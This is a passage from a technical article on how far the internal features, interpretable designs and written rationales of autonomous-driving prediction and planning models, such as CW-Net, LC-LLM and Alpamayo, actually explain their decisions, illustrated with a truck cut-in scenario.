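The autoencoder was not given the instruction as a label, but the planner received it as an input. The result therefore shows that the instruction could still be read from the last layer, which was necessary for the planner to follow it. The paper also gives separate accuracies of 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right. Together, these figures imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so a program that always answered "straight" would have been right at least 78% of the time.

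The clusters depend on how strongly two features must be correlated to be grouped together. A threshold of 0.35 gave four clusters, 0.20 merged nearly all the features into one, and 0.40 gave six. The results of a second method, which uses no threshold, mostly matched the four clusters. However, those four include only 161 of the 384 features, and the rest have no name even at this general level.

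The researchers also measured how much each input contributed to the features. They ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three route instructions and two past motions, stopped and moving steadily. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variance in the features, the instruction 26.1% and the past motion 24.0%. Combinations that included the image explained another 18.5%. The features therefore responded to the image, but about two thirds of their variance did not depend on it. These shares would change with other test inputs, for example if the past motion covered a wider range of speeds.

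To test more directly what the features mean, the researchers edited images by turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, then recorded which features changed. Separately, they amplified each feature and measured the change in the planner's braking. A feature that represents a reason to stop should become more active after the edit and increase braking when amplified. The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases and a correlation of only 0.172, so a feature's response to an edit gave little indication of its effect on braking.

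Some features did have reliable effects. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in every scene tested, even though it belongs to the cluster for driving straight at high speed. Someone who named the feature after its cluster would probably not have expected this effect.

The mismatch between what features correlated with and what they caused was even greater for curvature. Features that were more active when the planned path curved tended, if anything, to make it straighter when the researchers amplified them.

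All of these tests were open-loop, meaning the planner never had to continue driving from the situation that an edited feature produced. The paper therefore cannot show whether harder braking would have prevented or caused a collision. The image edits also did not add, remove or move any vehicles, so cut-ins were not tested.

### A test for lane changes

None of these driving studies tests whether a network represents another vehicle's coming lane change. Motzkus and Bernhard cite a 2025 workshop paper that used sparse autoencoders on trajectory prediction, so the tools are available for predictors as well as planners. For the truck scene, an engineer could combine them as follows:

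1. Collect frames from before any sideways movement, in which some targets are closing on a slower vehicle and others are not.
2. Train a probe to tell the two groups apart, and compare it with one trained on the raw inputs.
3. Edit the activations along the direction the probe has found, as if there were no slower vehicle.
4. Add up the probabilities of the predicted paths that end in the left lane, before and after the edit.
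5. Repeat the edit in random directions of the same size, and in several retrained copies of the network.

The fourth step uses the predictor's own output, so it does not rely on a second probe. If the edit cut the probability of a lane change from 0.60 to 0.15 and random edits left it near 0.60, the network would be using something close to "slower vehicle ahead". The engineer could then make the same edit in the recorded truck scene, where the target car is already drifting. If the output stayed at 0.80 there, the network's prediction would depend on the truck before the car started to move, but not afterwards.

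## Can a predictor be built so that its reasons can be read off?

Developers can design a model so that its steps have a meaning from the start, instead of using probes and sparse autoencoders to look for meaning after training. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are.

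Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three short rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate on records from Florida. She expects this to be common, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. The drift and truck networks are a small example of such a group, since they could make the same predictions on every recorded scene.

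The usual reply is that models simple enough to read do lose accuracy on harder problems. Rudin limits her strongest claim to data whose variables already have a meaning, such as age or number of offences. The 28 numbers that Kılınç and colleagues take from each motorway frame fit that description, but camera images do not, and city traffic with hundreds of lane segments is at best a borderline case. In a Waymo study, larger networks predicted paths better and failed less often in simulation. This suggests that a model small enough to read would be less accurate in cities, but the study did not test one.

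Lower accuracy also reduces safety. If LC-LLM's false-alarm rate rose from 3.3% to 5%, it would give about 49 false alarms in 1,000 ordinary motorway frames instead of 32. Whether a readable model justifies the extra false alarms depends on how much of it can be read.

### Decision trees and inverse planning

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) uses trees to infer where another vehicle is heading at junctions and roundabouts. Each possible goal G has its own tree, which gives the likelihood L of the observed behaviour s if the driver has that goal. Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with how common each goal is:

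P(G | s) = L(s | G) P(G) / Σ_G′ L(s | G′) P(G′)

Adapted to the truck scene, the method could use two goals, "move left" and "stay", with starting probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The tree for "move left" checks whether the vehicle ahead is more than 5 m/s slower, then whether the target's sideways speed exceeds 0.3 m/s. Both are true here, so the tree gives a likelihood of 0.60. The tree for "stay" gives 0.05. The probability of a lane change is then (0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.80. If removing the truck changes the likelihoods to 0.20 and 0.15, the same calculation, which can be done on paper, gives 0.31.

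Brewitt and colleagues report that GRIT is about as accurate as two deep-learning methods. They also used a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to prove properties of the trees for all possible inputs, which no set of test scenes can do. However, GRIT needs separate trees for each location. A tree can also learn a shortcut: if trucks and drift nearly always occur together in the recordings, training may put only one of them in the tree. An engineer could at least see which one by reading the tree.

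*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2021) describes IGP2, which predicts other drivers by planning on their behalf. For each goal, it calculates the best route from where the vehicle was first seen, with reward r̂. It then calculates the best route that begins with what the vehicle has actually done, with reward r̄. The likelihood is

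L(s | G) = exp(β(r̄ − r̂))

where β sets how strictly the method expects drivers to choose well. If the observed behaviour was a sensible way to reach the goal, the two rewards are close and the likelihood is near 1.

Suppose β is 1 and both goals start equally likely. For "move left", the target has lost 0.1 compared with the best route, so the likelihood is 0.90. For "stay", the target has lost 1.5, because a good driver would already have slowed down and kept to the middle of the lane, so the likelihood is 0.22. The probability of a lane change is again 0.80. Without the truck, there is no reason to slow down, so the loss for "stay" might shrink to 0.3, which would lower the probability of a lane change to 0.55.

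IGP2's reasons for predicting a manoeuvre are nearly the same as the driver's supposed reasons for making it, because the model computes its prediction from them. This requires assuming that drivers choose sensibly, so IGP2 treats a driver who drifts while reading a message as one who wants to overtake. Albrecht and colleagues tested the method in four simulated urban scenarios. Simulated drivers may be more rational than real ones, so the tests do not establish how much this assumption reduces accuracy in real traffic.

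### Discrete-choice and knowledge-graph models

Transport researchers have long described lane changes with discrete-choice models. Each option i gets a utility Vᵢ, a weighted sum of named quantities, and the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

The formula that stood in for the network in the truck scene, z = −2.6 + 5d + 8c, is a model of this kind with two options. Its weights show how much drift and closing speed matter, and they are the same in every scene. This limits accuracy, because the weight for drift can't be different on a bend than on a straight road unless someone adds a term for bends.

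Hybrid models add a neural network to an interpretable model to improve its accuracy. *Interpretable Goal-Based model for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Interactive Scenarios* (Ghoul, Yahiaoui and colleagues, 2023) combines a discrete-choice model of where a vehicle is heading with a network that predicts its path, and reports no loss of accuracy. How much such a design explains depends on how much of the prediction comes from each part. For example, if a neural term is added to the utility and contributes 1.02 of a total of 1.32, the readable weights account for less than a quarter of the total.

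A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "target – has vehicle ahead – at high risk". In *Vehicle Lane Change Prediction based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Bayesian Inference* (2024), Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues turned highD measurements into such facts, basing risk on the time to collision with each neighbouring vehicle. They reported an F1 score of 97.95% two seconds before a lane change and 93.60% three seconds before. A model with readable inputs therefore did not score obviously worse than opaque ones on these motorway recordings, although differences in labels and samples rule out an exact comparison.

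The facts are readable, but the step from facts to probability is less so. The method learns a list of numbers for every item and every relation, and trains them so that the first item's list plus the relation's list comes close to the last item's list. The distance between that sum and the last item's list determines how plausible a triple is. The individual numbers have no assigned meaning, just like the 256 numbers in an MTR token. An engineer can still change "high risk" to "low risk" and see how the result changes, but can't read the reason for it from the lists.

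### A bank of recorded motions

Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026), in *Recall to Predict*, try to make part of a modern path predictor readable. Their network, R2P, first retrieves paths from a bank of 4,096 taken from recorded traffic, then adjusts them to fit the scene. In the truck scene, an engineer could see that it had retrieved four paths that move left and two that brake.

Each path in the bank has a list of 128 numbers, arranged so that similar paths have similar lists. Six queries gather information about the target's recent motion and its neighbours. The network compares each query q with every path's list e and converts the similarities into weights:

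π = softmax(q̂·ê / τ)

The hats mean that both lists are rescaled to length 1. A small τ concentrates the weight on the best match, and training lowers τ from 5.0 to 0.25. The network then retrieves the path with the largest weight. A small change to a query usually leaves that choice the same, so training can't use the choice to work out how to adjust the network. The network therefore computes its output from the retrieved path, while training computes its adjustments from the smooth weights π.

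The table compares two sizes of R2P with earlier predictors on Waymo's validation data. R2P-M has 8.1 million weights and R2P-L 13.2 million.

| Model | minADE | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.605 m | 41.6% |
| EDA | 0.571 m | 43.5% |
| HPTR | 0.538 m | 41.5% |
| R2P-L | 0.558 m | 33.7% |
| R2P-M | 0.547 m | 28.6% |

R2P predicts good paths but is much worse at estimating how likely each one is. Its mAP is 8 to 13 points below MTR's. Vivekanandan and colleagues call their results on such measures "slightly less competitive" and mainly blame poorly calibrated confidence scores. The gap is more than slight for lane-change prediction, because the 0.80 in the truck scene is a sum of such scores.

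However, the loss of accuracy may come from R2P's training rule rather than its bank of motions. The rule gives credit only to the proposed path closest to the recording. Shi and colleagues trained a six-query version of MTR with a similar rule, and it also had a better minADE and a much worse mAP than the standard version. Comparing R2P with a copy that uses ordinary learned queries instead of the bank would be a fairer test of how much accuracy is lost by making the predictor readable.

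The retrieved paths also explain less than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the method "eliminates the 'black box'" of ordinary queries, but the paper calls the stage after retrieval "the black-box decoding phase". That stage uses the map, traffic lights and surrounding traffic to change the paths and assign their probabilities. It receives each path together with the opaque query that retrieved it, so the final prediction could in principle depend on the query and not on the path. An engineer could check this by replacing a retrieved left-hand path with a straight one. If the final prediction still moved left, the retrieved path would not have been the reason for it.

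The list of retrieved paths also doesn't show whether the network chose them because of the truck or the drift. To find out, the researchers use attention weights. About 42% of the weight goes to neighbouring road users, less than 8% to the target's own history and about half to an empty option that lets the network ignore its surroundings. They conclude that the model relies mostly on neighbours. The usual objection to attention maps applies, and the conclusion also needs checking against Makansi and colleagues' finding that, in older predictors, the target's own past contributed far more than its neighbours did.

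### Named concepts inside a planner

CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network, attaches names that people can understand to a step inside an existing network. Researchers at MIT and the automated-driving company Motional developed it for a planner, so it explains the ego vehicle's path, not a prediction about another vehicle. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. The final paper appeared in Nature on 2 September 2026.

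Motional's planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It receives a description of the road, the route and other road users rather than raw camera images. One part proposes paths τᵢ, and another combines each path with the scene to produce a list of numbers zᵢ. The last layer, R, turns zᵢ into a reward, which is high if the path resembles what a person would do. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

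CW-Net replaces the last layer with two new ones:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), rᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

C is a classifier with one output for each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". R′ computes the reward from those outputs alone. The researchers trained C on scenes labelled with these concepts, and trained R′ to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), the training data contained 130 million examples.

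In closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a driving benchmark, the wrapped planner's results were within 1% of the original's on every measure. Its concept detection was much less accurate, with an average precision of 23% and recall of 77%. A concept with exactly those figures would be correctly detected in 77 of every 100 scenes that contain it, and falsely detected in about 258 others. Incomplete labels might account for some of the false detections.

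### Three tests on a closed course

Kenny and colleagues then installed CW-Net in a test car with an experienced safety driver, who could see the concept scores as percentages.

In one test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off again. This is evidence that the parked vehicles caused the stops, although the move also changed the car's position relative to other things. The test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts ran alongside the decision without feeding into it. The score was therefore a probe's reading, so the test can't support the claim that the planner decides through its concepts.

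In another test, the car braked to a stop beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, though there was no such vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with nearly the same pattern of speeds and scores, so the cone was not the cause. The result is consistent with the planner having misclassified the scene as one with a stopped vehicle, but the researchers did not manipulate the concept's score. They could test this explanation directly by holding that score low and checking whether the planner still stopped the car.

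The last test involved a cyclist. The car always stopped safely, yet the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

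This is the best evidence that CW-Net is useful, because the car's behaviour alone would have given false reassurance. But the low score could equally have come from a shortage of cyclists in the training data or from a poor classifier attached to a planner that handled cyclists well. The researchers needed a separate investigation to determine which.

### What people learned from the concepts

To test whether other people would draw the same lessons, Kenny and colleagues showed the three situations to 120 people online. One group received CW-Net's explanations and the other generic ones. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Their average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

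The large effect shows that people changed their minds, but it doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. Someone who reads "close to another vehicle" will become less sure that the passenger zone made the car stop, probably even if the display is wrong. Testing a third group with a false but believable concept would have shown how much of the effect depended on the explanation being right.

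The Nature paper goes further by testing how well people can predict what the car will do. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) describes two online studies. The first had nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and the second, with 99 people, compared concepts with information about speed and steering. Both found improvements. MIT News calls the improvement significant but doesn't give its size.

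Prediction is a better test than agreement, but participants in the 99-person study may have been predicting a human driver rather than the planner. According to The Rundown, a person was driving the car when the researchers recorded the study's scenes on public roads. If participants had to predict the movements in those recordings, the concepts could have helped by describing the traffic well, whether or not they described how the planner would have decided. The Rundown also reports the developers' caution that CW-Net is a proof of concept tested on one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

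### Does the car brake because of the concept?

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because R′ receives only the concept scores. This is an advantage over a probe, which may detect information that later layers never use. An engineer can also change one score and recalculate the rewards. But the concept with the highest percentage is not necessarily the reason for what the car does.

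In Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) overstates the claim: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The article later describes the cyclist test, in which the backup system did the braking. The part of the planner that proposes paths can also make the car brake. If every candidate path involves slowing down, the car will slow down whatever the concept scores are.

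The display can mislead even when the concepts determine the choice, because the planner compares several paths but the driver sees the scores for only one. Suppose R′ is a weighted sum, with a weight of −1 for "cut-in" and −2 for "close to another vehicle", and the planner chooses between two paths.

| Path | "Cut-in" score | "Close" score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow slightly | 2 | 1 | −4 |
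| Keep speed | 2 | 3 | −8 |

The planner slows down. Converted to percentages, the scores of the chosen path are 88% for "cut-in" and 73% for "close to another vehicle". The "cut-in" score is the same for both paths, so it made no difference to the choice, but a driver shown these percentages would probably conclude that a cut-in was the main reason. Showing the differences between the best path and the next best would explain the choice more accurately.

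The units' names can also be misleading. At 23% precision, a unit called "approaching stopped vehicle" is active in many scenes without a stopped vehicle. It may respond to something broader, such as any scene in which human drivers tended to stop. If so, it could be wrong to say that the planner stopped because it detected a stopped vehicle, even when this unit's activation did make it stop.

Concept scores can also carry information unrelated to their names, a problem called concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a model to recognise only the handwritten digits 4 and 5, then used its two scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. The scores should have been uninformative, but the predictions were well above chance, evidently because the exact values reflected those digits'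 shapes.

CW-Net's design allows the same thing. The labels describe scenes, but R′ has to rank different paths through one scene. If the scores were the same for every path, all the rewards would be equal, so the scores must vary from path to path in ways the labels do not fully determine. The car also drove almost exactly as before despite such inaccurate concepts, which suggests that the scores carry more information about each path than their names imply.

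Some of this information would not appear on the display. In the 2024 description, R′ uses the raw scores, before they are converted to percentages. Raw scores of −5 and −10 both appear as less than 1%, but with a weight of 0.3 the difference changes the reward by 1.5. A concept that the driver takes to be absent could determine which of two paths is chosen. Rounding each score to "present" or "absent" before it reaches R′ would remove most of the hidden information. It would probably also make the driving worse, and the size of that loss would be a better estimate of how much readable reasons worsen the driving than the figure of less than 1%.

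The layers that compute the concepts remain as opaque as before. CW-Net can report that a scene resembles those labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but Kenny and colleagues concede that "it cannot explain why it believes so".

### A "cut-in" concept in the truck scene

The concepts that Kenny and colleagues list do not include cut-ins. Suppose an engineer adds a unit for cut-ins to the ego vehicle's planner, and in the truck scene the unit outputs 80% and the car slows down. If the car would have kept its speed with the unit held at 5%, "it slowed because it expected a cut-in" is a good answer to a question about the planner, at least if the unit is accurate and leakage is small. A safety driver would learn that the car had reacted to the neighbouring lane rather than, for instance, a shadow on the road.

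The cut-in unit would leave the prediction unexplained, because it is itself a lane-change predictor. Its 80% could depend on the truck, the drift or a quirk of the training data, just as the original 0.80 could. Its output does not identify which vehicle is likely to move, or when. Its meaning also depends on how people labelled the training scenes. If they counted only cars already crossing the line, the unit may have learned to detect lane changes rather than predict them. UN Regulation No. 157 states the sideways movement at which its first model begins to detect a cut-in, whereas a learned unit has no written threshold.

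The engineer could also create separate units for "target closing on slower vehicle", "target drifting left" and "gap in the left lane", and compute the cut-in score from those three. Setting the first unit to zero would then show how much the prediction depended on the truck. But the first unit would need to respond to slow trucks even when the target isn't drifting, and engineers would have to check this in scenes recorded before any sideways movement. Otherwise, the unit might partly be detecting drift.

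Adding levels also requires someone to think of every relevant fact. If drivers in the recordings often pulled out because a car was tailgating them, and no unit represents tailgating, the trained network will either lose that information, which makes it less accurate, or encode it in the scores of other units, which makes the explanation less faithful.

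## When a model explains itself in words, are those its reasons?

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues distinguished two kinds of written explanation in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). An introspective explanation draws on the driving network's internal state, while a rationalisation only justifies the car's behaviour afterwards. They built versions of both for a planner that predicts the car's own acceleration and change of course from dashboard-camera video.

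The planner uses attention to weight regions of each image. A separate LSTM then generates a sentence from the video and the planner's output. In the rationalising version, this LSTM has its own attention map, and nothing connects it to the planner's. One introspective version uses the planner's map directly. Another keeps its own map, but training adds a penalty when the two maps differ:

L = λ Σᵢ aᵢ (log aᵢ − log bᵢ)

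Here aᵢ is the planner's attention to image region i, bᵢ is the sentence generator's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the planner gives a truck 0.6 of its attention and the sentence generator gives it 0.1, the truck adds 0.6 × log 6 = 1.08 to the sum. In one clip, the planner's map covered the car in front, and the introspective models generated "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalising version generated "because it's turning to the right".

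Three people judged each explanation for 250 clips, and an explanation passed if at least two accepted it. The pass rate was 66.0% with the penalty, 64.0% for rationalisations and 62.4% with the shared map. The first and last differ from the rationalisations by only five and four clips, so they are weak evidence that access to the planner's attention improves the sentences. The judges also could not check what the planner had used, so they were rating plausibility.

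The training sentences came from people who watched recordings of human drivers and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these sentences are themselves rationalisations, and that nobody can write down what the planner was "thinking". The shared attention limits which parts of the image can inform the sentence, but it doesn't ensure that those parts affected the driving or that the sentence names the property that mattered.

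### A lane-change scene as text

LC-LLM predicts other vehicles' lane changes and gives written reasons. Peng and colleagues convert each highD scene into a text prompt. The prompt lists the number of lanes, the target vehicle's lane, type, speed and last two seconds of movement, and the type, speed and distance of the nearest vehicle in each of eight directions. The model writes its reasons first, then predicts one of the three manoeuvres and a position for each of the next four seconds.

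In an example from the LC-LLM paper, a truck 21 m ahead of the target vehicle is travelling at 86.90 km/h, and a car ahead in the left lane at 125.03 km/h. LC-LLM generates lines stating that the vehicle ahead is slower, that it is a truck and that the left front is free. It next writes "Potential behavior: Change to the left lane for overtaking", and then predicts a left lane change.

Peng and colleagues chose rules that a program followed to write the reasons used for training. The program treats any slower vehicle ahead as blocking the lane, a truck ahead as notable within 100 m, and sideways movement as notable above 1.5 km/h. In the truck scene, a steady drift of 0.4 m/s is only 1.44 km/h, so the program would list the truck and leave out the drift. A network trained on such labels would learn to write about the truck even if its prediction depended on the drift.

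The rules also omit vehicles behind the target. The prompt in the example includes a car 13 m behind in the left lane, doing 121 km/h. The target is doing about 91 km/h, so this car will draw level in roughly 1.5 s. The predicted path moves only 0.24 m sideways in the first two seconds and 2.69 m by the fourth, which is consistent with letting the faster car pass first. The model may well have used that car in its prediction, but its training included no explanations that cite a vehicle behind the target.

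The rules for choosing the training reasons partly depend on what the driver did next. "Change to the left lane for overtaking" and "Following and keep lane" both apply behind a slower vehicle, so the program needs the recorded outcome to choose between them. The training reasons are therefore rationalisations too, although the model has to generate its own reasons without being given the outcome.

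Peng and colleagues started from Llama 2, a general language model with 13 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained small additional tables on 144,000 scenes, minimising

L = −Σᵢ log P(Tᵢ | T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁, S)

S is the prompt, and Tᵢ is the i-th token, or piece of a word, in the correct answer. The loss treats both the reasons and the manoeuvre as text to reproduce, and has no term for whether the manoeuvre depends on the reasons. Fine-tuning raised the average F1 score from 21.0% to 97.1%.

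To judge the reasons, Peng and colleagues compared 100 outputs with the program's labels. They deducted 10 points for each wrong, missing or extra feature and 50 for a wrong potential behaviour. The average score was 97.2 out of 100, so LC-LLM imitates the labelling program very well, but the reasons it writes may not have produced its predictions. Peng and colleagues don't report editing the reasons to see whether the predictions change. LC-LLM can also add a freer explanation when the prompt asks for one, but the score covers only the reasons it was trained to write.

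### Planners that write before they act

Most newer driving models that give written reasons are planners. They are often called vision-language-action models because they take in images and output both text and a path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes Waymo's EMMA as producing language and plans jointly, but does not test it.

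NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a planner that generates a short rationale and then a path about six seconds long. A separate module, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into accelerations and curvatures. Writing 40 tokens takes 70 of the system's 99 milliseconds. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) quotes the prompt for Alpamayo 1, which also requests the reasoning before the trajectory.

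The order alone doesn't make the text a cause of the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can use the stored activations for the camera images and the car's past movement as well as those for the text. It could therefore compute the path without using the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes other models that compute the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text.

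NVIDIA built a dataset of 700,000 video segments to train Alpamayo-R1 to give reasons. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 generated the rest. Each label pairs a driving decision from a fixed list with causes visible in the two seconds before it, which prevents a rationale from citing something that had not yet happened. But the labellers had access to the following six seconds too, so they knew what the driver did before they wrote the reason for it.

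For a cut-in, the decision point is the moment the other car signals or, if it doesn't signal, starts to leave the centre of its lane. Labels may include the risk of a cut-in, but these examples mainly teach the planner to write about cut-ins that have visibly begun. The planner would need examples from earlier in the scene to learn explanations such as "Slowing because that car will soon want to pass the truck".

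### Rewarding reasons and rewarding agreement

After this training, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to improve a small, 0.5-billion-weight version of the planner. A larger model graded each rationale from 0 to 5 against the label. A rule-based check gave a reward of 1 if the speed and steering described in the text matched the path, and 0 otherwise. A third reward covered the quality and safety of the path.

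| Training | Grade of reasons | Agreement with path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| + reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| + rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| + all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons made them look much better but match the path less often. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasons and the path corrected this and also made the path more accurate.

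Agreement is still a weaker property than faithfulness. The check compares the action described in the text with the planned path but ignores the stated cause, so "slow down for the cut-in" and "slow down for the truck" would receive the same reward on the same path. Training could also improve agreement by changing the text to fit a path the planner would have chosen anyway.

Training on written reasons improved the model's paths. In difficult recorded scenes, minADE over six paths was 0.868 m, compared with 0.994 m for a version trained only on paths. But learning to write reasons may improve the activations that the path depends on, even if the text itself has no effect. Measuring the text's effect requires changing the text and keeping everything else the same.

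### Replacing the written decision

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained planners on about 50,000 scenes from the nuPlan benchmark, with rationales written by GPT-4.1. The planners received images, plus text giving the ego vehicle's current state, past movement and route. The table gives the planners' scores out of 100 over three seconds.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
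|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images, no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, but no ego motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| All inputs, with a contradictory decision in the reasoning | 92.39 | 92.17 |

For the last row, the researchers let the first planner write its reasons, then replaced the decision with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores barely changed. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and that the planner relies on the ego vehicle's motion and route.

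That conclusion fits these planners, but the test is easy. If a planner without images scores as well as one with them, most scenes probably require little more than continuing the current movement for three seconds. Written reasons might matter more in the rare scenes where another car cuts in, and an average over all scenes could hide that.

In a further test, the researchers kept the images the same but mirrored the sideways part of the ego vehicle's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned turn also changed direction, but in every output they inspected from one of the planners, the text still argued for the original direction. The edited history contradicts the images, which would seldom happen on the road, but the result shows that the text can describe the scene correctly and still misdescribe the planned path.

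### Measuring how far the path moves

Manalu and colleagues edited the text in four released planners and measured the change in the path directly. They adapted the method from research on general language models, which usually checks whether a single answer changes. In driving, even a harmless rewording can move the path a little, so they subtracted that effect:

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(reworded, original)

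D is the average distance between two paths. The table gives Δ in metres and, for comparison, the change caused by blanking the cameras. ORION's figures come from different recordings than the others.

| Edit to the text | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replaced with dots | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
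| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION generally respond more when the text is removed than when its meaning changes. Alpamayo-1.5, released in 2026, responds to all three changes of meaning. NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning, unlike the tested copy of Alpamayo-R1, which has the same architecture. This is some evidence that training can make the path depend on the text.

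Removing the text from Alpamayo-1.5 has barely more effect than rewording it. The either-cue network behaved similarly, giving 0.80 if it received either the truck or the drift. If the images already support a decision, removing the text makes little difference, but contradictory text can still change the path. In that case, the written reason can influence the path without being necessary for it.

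Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak because even the largest effect is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since a planner without cameras has no view of the road. A better standard would be how far the path should move if the planner followed the new text. Moving half a metre left instead of right changes the path by at most a metre, but braking at 1 m/s² instead of holding speed for six seconds changes the average position by 6 m and the final one by 18 m. An average effect of 0.64 m could therefore be large for small sideways moves and tiny for braking decisions. The measure also doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text described.

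### Removing the object that the text names

The researchers also erased the object that a planner's text gave as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, from every camera image. They then had the planner generate a new text and a new path. This produced 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The new texts no longer mentioned the missing objects, which is good evidence that the texts depend on the images and are not just stock phrases. But the paths did not always change with the texts. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". With the truck erased, it generated a text about nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give no figure for how often this happened.

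In unedited scenes, they checked whether the move a model stated, left or right, matched the side where its path ended. AutoVLA's text and path agreed in 187 of 202 scenes in one set of recordings. Alpamayo-1.5's agreed in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

The Alpamayo figures may exaggerate the problem. NVIDIA's labels define a nudge as a temporary shift, sometimes with a return to the original lane. By the end of a six-second path, the nudge may be over, and the car's position may depend mostly on the curve of the road. A check by NVIDIA, which compares the text with speed and steering along the path, showed 83% to 85% agreement after training with the agreement reward. But that check used different scenes and a smaller model, so it isn't conclusive. Comparing the path with the lane centre at the moment of the nudge would be a fairer test.

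AutoVLA shows why agreement between a model's text and its path can be misleading. The direction it states is nearly always correct, but rewriting the stated decision barely changes its path. The text and path probably agree because both depend on the same inputs, including a driving instruction.

All of these tests concern planners. Similar experiments on LC-LLM would be easy because its input is text. An engineer could change "Ahead is block" to "Ahead is free" in the generated reasons and see whether the predicted manoeuvre changes. Raising the truck's speed in the prompt would test whether the reasons and the prediction change together.

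### Uses and risks of written reasons

Written reasons have practical advantages even when they are not fully faithful. A passenger can understand a sentence more easily than an attention map, as Kim and colleagues point out. While the car is driving, software can compare the text with the path and raise an alarm if the text describes yielding but the path has the car accelerating. People can also ask follow-up questions, such as "Would you have slowed without the truck?" The answer is only more generated text, so engineers should check it by removing the truck from the input and running the model again.

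The main risk is that people trust an explanation because it is well written. Two of NVIDIA's trained versions both received a grade of 4.5 for their reasons, but one version's text matched its path 53% of the time and the other's 85%. Someone who read only the explanations would have had little basis for preferring the more consistent planner.

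## What could be established when a prediction failed on the road?

Investigators can often find out what an automated car predicted before a crash, because test cars and robotaxis record their sensor data and much of what their software computes. It is harder to establish why the car made that prediction. The best-documented cases are American. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes the recall reports that manufacturers file. A robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet has often installed new software before it files the report, so a "recall" may only record a fault the company has already dealt with.

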